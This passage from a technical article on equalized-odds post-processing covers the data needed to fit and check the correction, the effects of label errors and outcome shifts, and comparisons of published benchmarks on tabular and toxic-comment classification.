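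These figures let a reader compare methods at the same gap. Suppose another method reaches an accuracy of 0.74 with a gap of 0.1 in case A. That is higher than the strict correction's 0.70 but lower than the 0.75 the relaxed correction reaches at that gap.

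## The data needed to fit the correction and to check it

With either the strict or the relaxed correction, the gap that remains in real use depends on how many cases the lender has and whether it has recorded their groups and outcomes correctly.

### What fitting and running require

The lender needs the model's output and the applicant's group for every case, past or new, and the true outcome for past cases. The group is often hard to get. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, note that credit card companies aren't always allowed to ask applicants their race, yet have to prove that their decisions don't discriminate. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) describes needing to know group membership at decision time as a serious practical drawback of the 2016 method.

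The past cases should not come from the model's training data. A model that has memorized its training cases operates at (0, 1) in every group on those cases, so the linear program finds no gap to correct, even though the gap may be large on new applicants.

With two groups and yes/no outputs, the correction has only four numbers to fit. Woodworth and colleagues show that the amount of separate data needed to keep the gap in error rates between the groups within a given size therefore doesn't grow with the complexity of the original model. When a model is instead trained under a fairness constraint, the gap in the population can grow with the number of classifiers that the training chooses among. The lender can also refit the correction as new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model.

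### How many cases are enough

Hardt and colleagues assume that the lender knows every rate exactly. They argue that eight numbers describe a yes/no model with two groups, and that a sample gives accurate estimates of them when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. Estimates from a small sample are imprecise, however. In the opening table, which has 100 applicants per group, the TPR difference is 0.2, with a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.38, and the FPR difference is 0.1, with an interval from about −0.07 to 0.27.

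Equal rates in a sample don't imply equal rates in the population, and a rule without randomness usually can't make the rates exactly equal even in the sample. Woodworth and colleagues give the example of a sample with two truly positive people in one group and three in the other. The first group's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1, and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so they match only if the rule approves all the positives or none of them. A randomized rule can equalize the expected rates, but it still approves a whole number of people in each group, so the actual rates can differ.

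Woodworth and colleagues also calculate a sample size that is enough to tell a fair classifier from one with a gap of at least α. Their test flags a classifier if its gap in the sample exceeds α/2. It gives the right answer for both kinds of classifier with probability above 1 − δ if

n > 16·log(32/δ) / (α²·P_min)

where log is the natural logarithm and P_min is the population share of the rarest combination of group and outcome, such as orange repayers. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and P_min = 0.05, this is 16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.05), or about 207,000 cases. About 10,300 of them belong to the rarest combination.

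A standard-error calculation suggests that a much smaller sample is enough. A TPR of 0.8 measured on 500 positives has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 0.018. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 0.025, so its 95% interval is about ±0.05. If the rarest combination of group and outcome makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 500 cases of it.

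Part of the discrepancy arises because the test must estimate both the TPR and the FPR difference to within 0.05, whatever the true rates are. That takes about 1,000 cases in each combination, or 20,000 in all, by the usual normal approximation. The remaining factor of ten arises because the formula has to hold for every possible population and allow for samples that happen to contain few cases of the rarest combination. So 207,000 cases are sufficient but probably far more than necessary. In both calculations, halving the gap to be detected quadruples the required sample, and extra cases from the largest group hardly help.

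Audits often work with far fewer positives. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) compares TPRs by race on a diabetes dataset where the smallest groups have 43 and 31 positives. If the rates are near 0.5, the interval for their difference is about ±0.23. The study also reran its models under different numerical settings and checked whether each gap stayed below 0.05. The result changed under at least one setting for six of the 17 gaps whose sampling interval contained 0.05, and for none of the other 43 gaps.

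When outcomes take a lot of work to establish, cases with unknown outcomes can help. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, consider medical audits, where labelling one image can take 2 to 15 minutes. They use a small labelled sample to model the outcome in each group, then average the model's predictions over a large unlabelled sample. In two real audits, this cut the variance of the estimates by about half, as doubling the number of labelled cases would. The labelled sample must be chosen at random, so a lender can't use this method to fill in the outcomes of people it refused.

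### Wrong, private or missing group labels

Suppose that in case A, with equal groups and a base rate of 0.5, one in five group labels is wrong at random. Each recorded group is then a mix of the two true groups. Recorded group 0 operates at 0.8 × (0.1, 0.9) + 0.2 × (0.3, 0.7) = (0.14, 0.86), and recorded group 1 at (0.26, 0.74). The table shows the results.

| What the lender does | Gap between recorded groups | Gap between true groups | Accuracy |
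|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the model uncorrected | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Fits on recorded groups, runs on true ones | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Fits and runs on recorded groups | 0 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Allows for the errors when fitting, runs on recorded groups | 0.14 | 0 | 0.67 |

Awasthi and colleagues studied the case in the second row, where the lender can verify a new applicant's group but has unreliable records for past ones. The errors make the groups look more alike than they are, so the correction is too small. They prove that the correction still can't widen the TPR or FPR difference if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group label must be unrelated to the model's decision. Second, for each outcome, the two groups' shares of wrong labels must add up to at most 1, with neither share equal to 1.

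If either condition fails, the correction can widen the gap. When Awasthi and colleagues falsified the labels only of people the model had misclassified, the gap on the Adult income data grew sharply even at moderate error levels. Small samples can also widen the gap. On a drug-use dataset of 1,885 people, Awasthi and colleagues guessed gender from two personality scores and were wrong 40% of the time. The correction reduced the FPR difference from 0.106 to 0.065 for amphetamines but raised it from 0.052 to 0.073 for cannabis. They attribute the increase to the small sample, since the difference also rose when they fitted the correction with the true genders.

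In the third row, the lender uses unreliable group labels throughout. Its records show perfect equality, even on fresh data, but more than half the true gap remains. Mozannar and colleagues warn that results can falsely appear equal in this way in their work on group labels that people randomize themselves to protect their privacy. Each person reports their true group with a known probability, here 0.8, and another group otherwise.

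The lender can work back to the true rates because it knows that probability. In the example, the recorded difference of 0.12 is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true difference, which is therefore 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. Mozannar and colleagues then change the linear program so that it equalizes the true groups' rates, as in the last row. The lender leaves recorded group 1 alone and reverses about 36% of recorded group 0's decisions. Accuracy is 0.67, compared with 0.70 when the labels are right. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the sampling error, so the lender needs about 2.8 times as many cases for the same precision. If people reported their true group only 60% of the time, it would need 25 times as many.

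Synthetic data offer another way to protect privacy. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) is a benchmark of models trained on artificial records generated under a privacy guarantee. In this benchmark, equalized-odds post-processing behaved much the same at every privacy level.

People can sometimes choose whether to state their group. Mozannar and colleagues show that the rates measured among those who do are still correct if, within each group and outcome, the choice is unrelated to the model's decision. This condition fails if, for example, orange repayers with high scores are more willing to state their group than those with low scores.

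When group membership is missing, many organizations guess it, for instance from surname and address. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) shows that a predictor can be fair between the guessed groups but not between the true ones. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that guessed race can hide a real disparity or create a false one. Mozannar and colleagues propose weighting each case by the probability that the person belongs to the group. For equalized odds, that probability must depend on the person's true outcome as well as their features, or the estimate can stay wrong however large the sample.

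The lender can't find these errors from the recorded labels alone. It has to verify group membership for a random sample of people, then compare how common the errors are among those the model approved and those it refused.

### Outcomes that past decisions hid or changed

A real lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If it fit the correction on the applicants in the opening table, it would have outcomes for only 56 blue and 42 orange applicants, all approved. Both rates would be 1 in both groups, so the measured gap would be zero. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail, where judges' earlier decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict.

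*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) fills in the missing outcomes with a second model's predictions, so that model's errors carry over into the measured gap. A lender could avoid relying on predictions by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse, though some of them would default.

Decisions can also change outcomes. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020) give the example of a school district that assigns tutors to students at risk of failing. Failing is the positive class, so a student who would have failed without a tutor but passed with one appears in the data as a negative, just like a student who never needed help.

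In their example, 60% of the minority students who would fail without help already have tutors, compared with 40% in the majority. Suppose tutoring keeps half of these tutored students from failing, and in each group a model flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass, which satisfies equalized odds.

| Of 100 students who would fail without a tutor | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
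| Already have a tutor | 60 | 40 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 30 | 20 |
| Fail | 70 | 80 |
| Flagged by the model | 3 + 56 = 59 | 2 + 64 = 66 |

The model flags a smaller share of the minority students who need help. If tutoring saved 80% instead of half, the figures would be 46 and 58. A district that tutored exactly the students the model flagged would then reach fewer than the 60 minority students in need it reached before.

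Mishler and colleagues therefore replace the observed outcome with the outcome a person would have had without the intervention. Equal error rates on that outcome are called counterfactual equalized odds. To estimate them, they use one model for the chance μ of failing without a tutor and another for the chance e of getting one. Each tutored student counts as μ in the totals, and each untutored one as

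μ + (Y − μ)/(1 − e)

where Y is 1 for a fail and 0 for a pass. With μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, an untutored student who fails counts as 1.6 and one who passes as −0.4. These values make no sense individually, but their average is right. The error in the averages depends on the product of the two models' errors, so one good model can make up for a mediocre one. The rest of the method is a linear program like the earlier one, with a slack for each error rate. The extra features are necessary only for fitting.

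This works only if every kind of student has some chance of going without a tutor, one student's tutoring doesn't affect another's results, and the recorded features capture everything that influenced both the tutoring and the outcome. If the first condition fails, the data can show it, because some students' estimated chance of getting a tutor will be close to 1. The last condition is a matter of judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes it as hard to justify for patients after cardiac arrest, because the treatment decisions that hide outcomes may depend on things doctors saw at the bedside and never recorded. In that study, experts judge what would have happened in the uncertain cases.

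Mishler and colleagues tried their method on COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants with a slack of 0.05. On the half of the data held out for testing, the FPR difference shrank from 0.24 to 0.05, but the interval around the new estimate ran from 0.12 in the original direction to 0.02 in the opposite direction. More than 2,600 test cases were therefore too few to confirm that the true difference was within the slack. They present the result as an illustration because they could not assess whether the conditions held.

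### Biased outcome labels

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Gao and Gronsbell cite a commercial system that chose US patients for extra care by using their predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for their needs. Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had worse access to care, so the system selected too few of them.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) measures how such errors affect models. Changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative lowered that group's TPR and affected fairness more than underrepresenting the group in the data did. The correction can offset this drop if only the training labels are biased, but not if the labels used to fit the correction have the same bias.

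Suppose a classifier has a true FPR of 0.2 and a true TPR of 0.8 in each of two groups, and each group has 100 positives and 100 negatives. In one group, the records wrongly list a random 25 of the positives as negatives. The classifier approves 20 of those 25 and 20 of the actual negatives, so the group's recorded FPR is (20 + 20)/125 = 0.32, while its recorded TPR is still 0.8. Because the true FPRs are equal, changing people's decisions to remove the recorded difference of 0.12 would create a real difference.

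A new test set with the same label bias would show a gap near zero. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) defines label bias as systematic errors that differ by group in both the training and test labels, so more data of the same kind don't help. The lender needs a better measure of the outcome for at least a sample of cases, as when researchers compare patients' costs with how ill the patients are.

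### A population that changes after fitting

Equalized odds still holds after a common kind of shift, in which base rates change but the features of repayers and of defaulters in each group stay the same. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that every group's TPR and FPR then stay the same. Suppose both groups have an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.6, and the orange base rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The orange approval share rises from 42% to 45%, which would upset demographic parity, but the equalized-odds gap remains zero.

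However, the shared operating point may no longer be the one with the lowest expected loss. In case A, if the base rate fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the gap would stay at zero, but refusing everyone would be more accurate than the fitted rule.

Other changes can reopen the gap. A recession may cause defaults among people with good credit histories, or an advertising campaign may attract a new kind of applicant. Asiaee and Aryan think their assumption is most plausible when the underlying risk changes but the way features relate to outcomes does not. A new version of the model also changes the rates, so the lender has to refit the correction.

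Some changes in a group's FPR and TPR can be detected before any outcomes arrive, because the group's approval share always lies between the two rates. With an FPR of 0.3 and a TPR of 0.6, for example, the share is between 30% and 60%. If it falls outside that range by more than chance would explain, the rates have changed, but they may also have changed if it stays inside.

### A checking procedure

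1. Use fresh data. Keep a test set that played no part in training the model or fitting the correction, and verify the groups and outcomes of a random sample of it.

2. Report each group's TPR and FPR with the number of cases behind them, a 95% interval for each rate and one for each difference. Then compare the whole interval with the largest acceptable gap. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's audit of software that handles health insurers' advance approval of treatment, does this with a limit of 5 percentage points. If the interval extends past the limit on one side and not the other, the result is undecided, and the lender needs more cases.

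3. Calculate the rates both from the fitted probabilities and from the actual draws. The first calculation gives the expected effect of the rule without the noise of the lottery. The second shows what happened to people. In case A, the draws alone can move group 0's TPR by about 0.04 either way with 500 positives, and by about 0.13 with 40. A larger discrepancy suggests a fault in the software, such as the rounding problem in AIF360.

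4. Check intersecting groups, such as orange women over 60, because the correction equalizes rates only between the groups it receives and can harm groups within them. A TPR of 0.6 for blue applicants could be 0.8 for men and 0.4 for women. These groups are small, so the intervals matter even more. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) measured differences in approval shares on standard datasets and found that, for one small group, a fixed limit of 0.1 reported a violation in about half of the random train-test splits. A test based on intervals gave the same answer every time, which was that the data could not establish one.

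5. Repeat the check when enough new outcomes have arrived, and whenever the model, the applicants or the way of recording outcomes changes. Refit on one part of the new data and test on another.

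## Results on tabular benchmarks

Researchers have mostly used tabular data, where each row is a person and each column a feature, to look for fair predictors that outperform the corrected one. In the largest comparison, Cruz and Hardt found none that did. Several later comparisons seem to contradict them, but most of the disagreement comes from differences in how the researchers set up the correction.

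### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used six datasets. Five are prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey (ACS), a large US census survey. The sixth is the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), where the task is to predict whether someone uses medical services at least ten times a year.

They ran each census task twice, once with four racial groups (White, Black, Asian and Other) and once with only White and Black people. Adding MEPS, which has three groups, gives 11 settings. In each setting they trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods, or 1,000 models, with randomly chosen hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

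The 20 methods combine four kinds of model with five ways of making them fairer. The models are logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; random forests, which average many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct earlier errors; and neural networks.

| Fairness method | How it works | Kinds of model | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trains for accuracy alone | All four | 4 |
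| Learned fair representations | Replaces the features with new ones that reveal less about the group | All four | 4 |
| Correlation remover | Removes correlations between the features and the group | All four | 4 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Retrains repeatedly with new case weights, then mixes the resulting models at random | All four | 4 |
| Grid search | Tries a fixed grid of case weights and keeps the best model | All but neural networks | 3 |
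| FairGBM | Builds the constraint into gradient boosting | Gradient boosting | 1 |

Many published methods are missing because far fewer have code that others can readily use.

### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons often made two errors, one of which was to compare methods at different gaps, for example the strict correction against a method that leaves a small gap.

The other error is to compare methods that start from different models. In case A with equal groups and a base rate of 0.5, suppose a rival reaches an accuracy of 0.76 with a gap of 0.1, where the relaxed correction reaches 0.75. The rival may handle fairness better, or its underlying scores may simply be more accurate. Unprocessing separates these explanations by working out how accurate the rival would be without its fairness constraint:

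1. Take the scores of any trained model, including one trained with a fairness method.
2. On validation data, choose the threshold for each group that gives the fewest errors, ignoring the gap. This gives the unprocessed model.
3. Compare the accuracy of the unprocessed models and select the best.
4. Apply the relaxed correction to the selected model's scores, once for each allowed gap.
5. On separate test data, compare the results with all the original models.

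If the rival's unprocessed accuracy is 0.84, it started from better scores than the model in case A, whose uncorrected accuracy is 0.80. The right comparison is then with a correction of the rival's own scores. If that correction reaches 0.78 at a gap of 0.1, the rival's fairness method has added nothing, but if it reaches only 0.74, the method achieves something that post-processing cannot.

Unprocessing hardly changes a model trained for accuracy alone. Such a model's scores tend to be calibrated within each group, and for calibrated scores the best threshold is the same in every group. Approving someone with a score of s has an expected loss of c_FP·(1 − s), and refusing them has an expected loss of c_FN·s. Approval therefore has the lower expected loss whenever s is above c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN), which is 0.5 when c_FP and c_FN are equal. Unprocessing changes models trained under a fairness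 constraint much more. On ACSIncome, it moved them to about the same accuracy and gap as the unconstrained models.

### One model matched or beat the rest

In all 11 settings, the most accurate model, once corrected, matched or beat every other model at every gap. "Matched" means that any difference was within the 95% confidence interval.

The most accurate model always used gradient boosting, but it did not always come from ordinary training. The table shows the census tasks with four racial groups.

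| Task | People | Prediction | Fairness method behind the best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 1.6 million | Income | None |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 1.1 million | Health insurance coverage | None |
| ACSTravelTime | 1.4 million | Commuting time | Correlation remover |
| ACSEmployment | 2.3 million | Employment status | Correlation remover |
| ACSMobility | 0.6 million | Change of address | Grid search |

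A fairness method produced the most accurate scores on three of the five tasks. This fits Cruz and Hardt's advice to correct the best available model, but following it may require trying fairness methods as well as ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods gain accuracy because they use more computing time. Exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary gradient boosting, while solving the linear program for the correction usually took a few seconds.

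Among the other methods, exponentiated gradient and FairGBM offered the best trade-offs. Learned fair representations could make the gap small, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

The two-group settings are easier tests. On ACSIncome, the most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four groups but only 0.16 between White and Black people. On ACSMobility and ACSEmployment, the two-group gap was below 0.01, so post-processing had almost nothing to correct.

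The finding also may not extend to images or text, which Cruz and Hardt did not test. MEPS has only 49,075 people, and its confidence intervals were the widest, so a match there is weaker evidence than a match on ACSIncome. Cruz and Hardt add that models trained on small datasets may produce scores further from the ideal, in which case other methods can do better, as in Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples.

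### An audit where strict thresholds did badly

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) reports much worse results from post-processing on four of the same census tasks. The study simulates an auditor who compares several fairness methods and recommends one. The candidates are ordinary training, reweighing (which weights the training cases so that group and outcome are unrelated), two methods that create artificial cases by blending real ones, and strict equalized-odds thresholds. Tomar used logistic regression for the main results and tested the models on later years or on states left out of the training data.

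On average, the strict thresholds lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points compared with ordinary training and narrowed the equalized-odds gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points. Both effects varied by task.

| Task | Loss of accuracy (points) | Reduction in the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 9.5 | 13.6 |
| ACSEmployment | 9.2 | 4.9 |
| ACSPublicCoverage | 11.6 | 11.7 |
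| ACSMobility | 22.8 | 4.6 |

Part of this loss arises because Tomar set the thresholds to maximize balanced accuracy, while the other methods optimized plain accuracy. Suppose 80% of people are truly positive. Approving everyone gives an accuracy of 0.80 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. A rule with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4 scores 0.60 on both. Switching to the second rule therefore improves balanced accuracy but lowers plain accuracy by 20 points, even with no fairness constraint.

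The average loss in balanced accuracy was 5.7 points. This is a better measure of how much the constraint reduces performance, but it is probably too low. The uncorrected model was not optimized for balanced accuracy and would probably have scored higher with thresholds chosen for it. Unprocessing would have provided this missing comparison. The averages also appear to include runs in which Tomar hid some or all of the group labels to test the effect of incomplete records.

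The worst-off combination of race and sex lost no more than the population as a whole. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points for both, and balanced accuracy fell by 3.2 points for that combination, compared with 5.7 for the population. But the worst-off combination can change after the correction, so Tomar also followed each combination separately. In the median case, the hardest-hit combination lost 7.6 points more accuracy than the population did. Changing only the random seed of an uncorrected model already produced a gap of 5.6 points. For balanced accuracy, the gap was 5.6 points with the correction and 6.2 with a change of seed. Tomar concludes that the thresholds lowered performance for everyone and did not shift the harm onto one subgroup.

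### What the 94.2% figure measures

The most striking number in the audit is that strict thresholds harmed a subgroup in 94.2% of "improvement cases". An improvement case is one in which a method narrows a gap between races or between sexes by at least one point. The gap can be in error rates or in approval shares. Tomar counts the case as a subgroup regression if either of two things also happens:

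- The same kind of gap across combinations of race and sex widens by at least one point.
- Accuracy in the worst-off combination falls by at least half a point.

Many such regressions happen by chance, because the combinations are small. When Tomar compared pairs of uncorrected models with different seeds, 55.0% of the apparent improvements came with a regression. The seed also determined who was sampled, so this baseline reflects a complete rerun of the audit.

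The 94.2% rate is high even compared with 55.0%, but it mostly reflects the general loss of accuracy. Among the improvement cases for strict thresholds, the gap across combinations widened in only 13.4%, about half the 26.8% that changing the seed produced, while accuracy in the worst-off combination fell in 93.0%. When Tomar used balanced accuracy instead, the overall rate dropped to 74.6%, against a baseline of 50.2%.

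Tomar's imagined auditor, who recommends a method only if its accuracy is within one point of ordinary training, would also have rejected most of these corrections. Just 1.7% of the improvement cases for strict thresholds (256 of 15,147) meet this rule. Among those 256, the regression rate was 61.7%, with a 95% interval from 53.5% to 70.1%. The interval includes the 55.0% baseline, so these cases give no clear evidence of extra harm to subgroups. However, the rule removes the cases with large losses of accuracy, which are the most likely to count as regressions. The 1.7% may matter more to a decision maker than the 61.7%, because it shows how rarely the strict correction met the accuracy rule in this audit.

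One effect on subgroups exceeded chance. When accuracy fell in the worst-off subgroup, a different subgroup became the worst-off in 73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4% when only the random seed changed.

### Three smaller comparisons

*Where to Intervene?* benchmarks eight fairness methods on models trained on artificial records with a privacy guarantee. The datasets are Adult, COMPAS, the Utah part of ACSIncome and one fully simulated dataset, each with two groups. The comparison covers three kinds of model, 12 levels of privacy and 20 random seeds. The equalized-odds correction is AIF360's, which works on yes/no labels.

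The better of two post-processing methods, equalized-odds post-processing and reject-option classification, beat the best pre-processing method in 72.8% of 11,088 matched comparisons and the best method that acts during training in 79.2%. Reject-option classification changes decisions near the threshold to reduce disparities. The comparisons used a score that combines distance from perfect accuracy (or from a perfect F1-score, another performance measure) with distance from a zero gap. The average advantage was 0.020 over pre-processing and 0.029 over training methods. At an accuracy of 0.80, narrowing a gap from 0.15 to 0.10 improves the score by about 0.02.

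These results don't show how well the method achieves equalized odds, because the gap in the score is a difference in either TPR or approval share, and *Where to Intervene?* doesn't measure FPR differences. The winning method in a given comparison may also be reject-option classification rather than the equalized-odds correction. Post-processing had the advantage of being fitted on real data, while the models were trained on artificial records, but fitting it on private artificial data did not change the overall ranking.

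In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) studied 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States. They predicted whether patients would drop out early and whether they would stay longer than 180 days. The table shows the results for gradient boosting, with Black and White patients as the groups.

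| Method | Dropout: gap | Dropout: accuracy | Over 180 days: gap | Over 180 days: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.268 | 0.626 | 0.235 | 0.659 |
| Reweighing | 0.032 | 0.625 | 0.079 | 0.658 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.045 | 0.634 | 0.008 | 0.657 |
| Equalized-odds thresholds | 0.014 | 0.624 | 0.009 | 0.626 |

For dropout, separate thresholds nearly closed a large gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The uncorrected model had a higher TPR and FPR for Black patients, so it predicted dropout more readily for them. But it distinguished patients who dropped out from those who stayed about equally well in both groups, so adjusting the thresholds could equalize the error rates with little loss of accuracy.

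The results for staying beyond 180 days seem to contradict Cruz and Hardt. Exponentiated gradient and the thresholds reached almost the same gap, but exponentiated gradient was 3 points more accurate. The objective used to choose the thresholds probably explains at least part of the difference. Only 39% of episodes lasted more than 180 days, so predicting "no" for everyone gives an accuracy of about 0.61. That constant predictor satisfies equalized odds, so a correction that maximized plain accuracy should not do noticeably worse. Yet with logistic regression and age groups, the thresholds had an accuracy of only 0.571. They must have been chosen to maximize something else, such as balanced accuracy.

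The thresholds failed on the neural network, narrowing the racial gap for dropout only from 0.283 to 0.201 and widening the gap for staying beyond 180 days from 0.212 to 0.226. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores cluster near 0 and 1, leaving little room to adjust the thresholds. That can't fully explain the failure, because random mixing can equalize error rates even when the only outputs are yes and no. In a dataset this large, such a gap suggests a fault in the fitting or the software.

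Wang and colleagues also found that the thresholds usually lowered the FPR for Black patients and raised it for White patients. In some cases the FPR rose in both groups, which can happen when the correction makes decisions less accurate for both.

*BiasGuard* (Cohen-Inger, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds with its own post-processing method. The method changes the group recorded for a person and checks whether the model's decision changes. If the decision changes, the method generates similar artificial people from the other group and averages their scores with the person's own. All the tests used random forests and two groups. The table gives the larger of the average TPR and FPR differences.

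| Dataset and attribute | People | No correction | Thresholds | BiasGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, sex | 20,798 | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| Surgery, age | 14,635 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.058 |
| Recruitment, sex | 4,000 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
| Adult, race | 32,561 | 0.077 | 0.224 | 0.068 |
| COMPAS, sex | 7,217 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.095 |

Cohen-Inger and colleagues report that the thresholds made fairness 16% worse on average, measured by the mean of the TPR and FPR differences. Without the Adult dataset, the thresholds would have improved fairness by 17% on average. They also lowered accuracy by up to 0.6 points. BiasGuard lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points but took 11 to 31 times as long to run as the uncorrected model.

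The thresholds may have been fitted to a constraint other than equalized odds. On Adult, they made the two groups' approval rates nearly equal, moving the ratio from 1.92 to 0.96, but increased the TPR difference from 0.08 to 0.22. A demographic-parity constraint, which is Fairlearn's default, would produce this pattern. Cohen-Inger and colleagues don't state which constraint they used. Until someone reruns the test with equalized odds, it provides little evidence about the 2016 method.

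### Why the results differ

Cruz and Hardt asked whether any other method is more accurate at the same gap in error rates between groups, while Tomar asked how much accuracy the strict correction loses. Post-processing can be the most accurate way to equalize error rates and still lose too much accuracy to be worth using. The two comparisons also used different versions of post-processing.

| Comparison | Constraint | Objective | Kind of model | Groups | Input |
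|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Hardt | A range of gaps | Accuracy | Gradient boosting, the best of 1,000 models | Two to four | Scores |
| Tomar | Strict | Balanced accuracy | Logistic regression, then random forest | Race, sex and their combinations | Scores |
| *Where to Intervene?* | Strict | Balanced accuracy | Three kinds | Two | Labels |
| Wang and colleagues | Strict | Probably not plain accuracy | Four kinds | Two or three | Scores |
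| Cohen-Inger and colleagues | Probably demographic parity | Not stated | Random forest | Two | Not stated |

The constraint matters most for Tomar's 1.7% figure. A strict correction can't leave a larger gap to stay within one point of the original accuracy. A relaxed correction that maximizes accuracy can, because with enough slack it returns the original decisions. The auditor could then ask how much of the gap the method removes while losing one point of accuracy, which Tomar's results don't show.

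The potential loss depends on the kind of model. In Cruz and Hardt's main charts for ACSIncome and ACSPublicCoverage, no logistic regression came close to the best combinations of accuracy and gap. Tomar repeated the audit with random forests and got a similar regression rate, 93.5%, so a stronger model alone does not remove the problem.

The number and size of the groups matter because the shared operating point must lie within every group's ROC hull. Cruz and Hardt kept only the largest racial groups. Tomar used as many as nine racial categories and 18 combinations of race and sex. On average, about 12 of those combinations had at least 25 people in the test data. A small group's measured ROC curve can be too low by chance, and the strict correction then lowers the accuracy of every other group to match it.

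Post-processing usually does worse with labels than with scores, so using labels can't explain why it did well in *Where to Intervene?*. The use of labels would matter more in a comparison that post-processing lost.

A direct test would be to repeat Tomar's audit with gradient boosting, plain accuracy as the objective and a range of allowed gaps. This would show how much of the 13.3-point loss comes from equalizing error rates across many small groups and how much comes from the audit's choice of model, objective and allowed gap.

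### Weak datasets

COMPAS appears in two of these comparisons and in much of the earlier literature, but Cruz and Hardt left it out, citing work that found serious problems in how the data were gathered. These include biased measurement and label leakage, where the features contain information about the outcome that a real prediction could not use. The dataset is also small, and its size depends on how researchers filter it. *Where to Intervene?* uses 5,050 people and *BiasGuard* uses 7,217, so results from different papers may describe different populations.

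They also excluded German Credit, another common benchmark. Its data date from 1973 to 1975, and errors in its coding make it impossible to recover each person's sex reliably, so a correction for sex may equalize error rates between the wrong groups. The dataset also has only 1,000 people, which leaves 200 in a 20% test set. Even with two equal groups and half of each group truly positive, each TPR would depend on 50 people. If both rates were 0.8, the 95% interval for their difference would be about ±0.16.

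The five census tasks are large and recent by comparison, but they are not independent tests, because they all come from the same survey. That survey also supplied Tomar's data and part of the data for *Where to Intervene?*. The tasks are built from survey answers, and no loan or job depends on the predictions. They can show how accuracy and error rates change, but not how a lender's customers would respond to the corrected decisions.

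## Results on text classification

Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data. Almost all the direct evidence on how the 2016 method performs on text comes from one study. Baldini and colleagues applied the method to classifiers that detect toxic comments and, to their knowledge, were the first to use post-processing on a language task. Later researchers mostly tested related methods or used fairness measures other than equalized odds.

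### What "group" means for a comment

In lending data, the protected attribute describes the applicant, but comment datasets seldom record who wrote a comment, so researchers define the group by what the comment mentions. Baldini and colleagues compare comments that mention any religion with all other comments, and do the same for race and for gender (which includes sexual orientation). A comment attacking Muslims therefore counts as "religion" even if its writer isn't Muslim, and a Muslim's comment about football counts as "no religion".

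The positive class is "toxic", so a false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags. If the FPR is higher for comments that mention religion, moderation suppresses more harmless discussion of religion. If the TPR is lower for these comments, moderation misses more of the abuse in them.

Baldini and colleagues use broad groups partly because most narrower ones each make up well under 1% of the data, and partly because the narrower ones overlap, while the correction requires each comment to be in only one group. In their main test set, 40% of the comments that mention men also mention women. But broad groups can hide large differences. In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) used Google's PaLM 2 language model and found that the FPR for comments mentioning Muslims was 1.89 times that for comments mentioning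 Christians. Equalizing error rates between "religion" and "no religion" may not change that ratio.

Studies of the same comments also define toxicity differently. Several people rated each comment in the Civil Comments collection, the source of the Jigsaw dataset below. Baldini and colleagues count a comment as toxic if its toxicity score is above 0.5, while Atwood and colleagues count it if at least one rater called it toxic. The two studies therefore label different sets of comments as toxic, and their error rates aren't comparable.

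### Fourteen models and two datasets

Baldini and colleagues took 14 language models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, to recognize toxicity. The models ranged from 12 million to 400 million parameters. The Jigsaw dataset contains comments on news articles, and HateXplain contains posts from Twitter and the similar site Gab.

| | Jigsaw | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|
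| Training texts | 1,443,899 | 15,383 |
| Development texts | 360,975 | 1,922 |
| Test texts | 97,320 | 1,924 |
| Test texts that mention religion | 3,316 | 468 |
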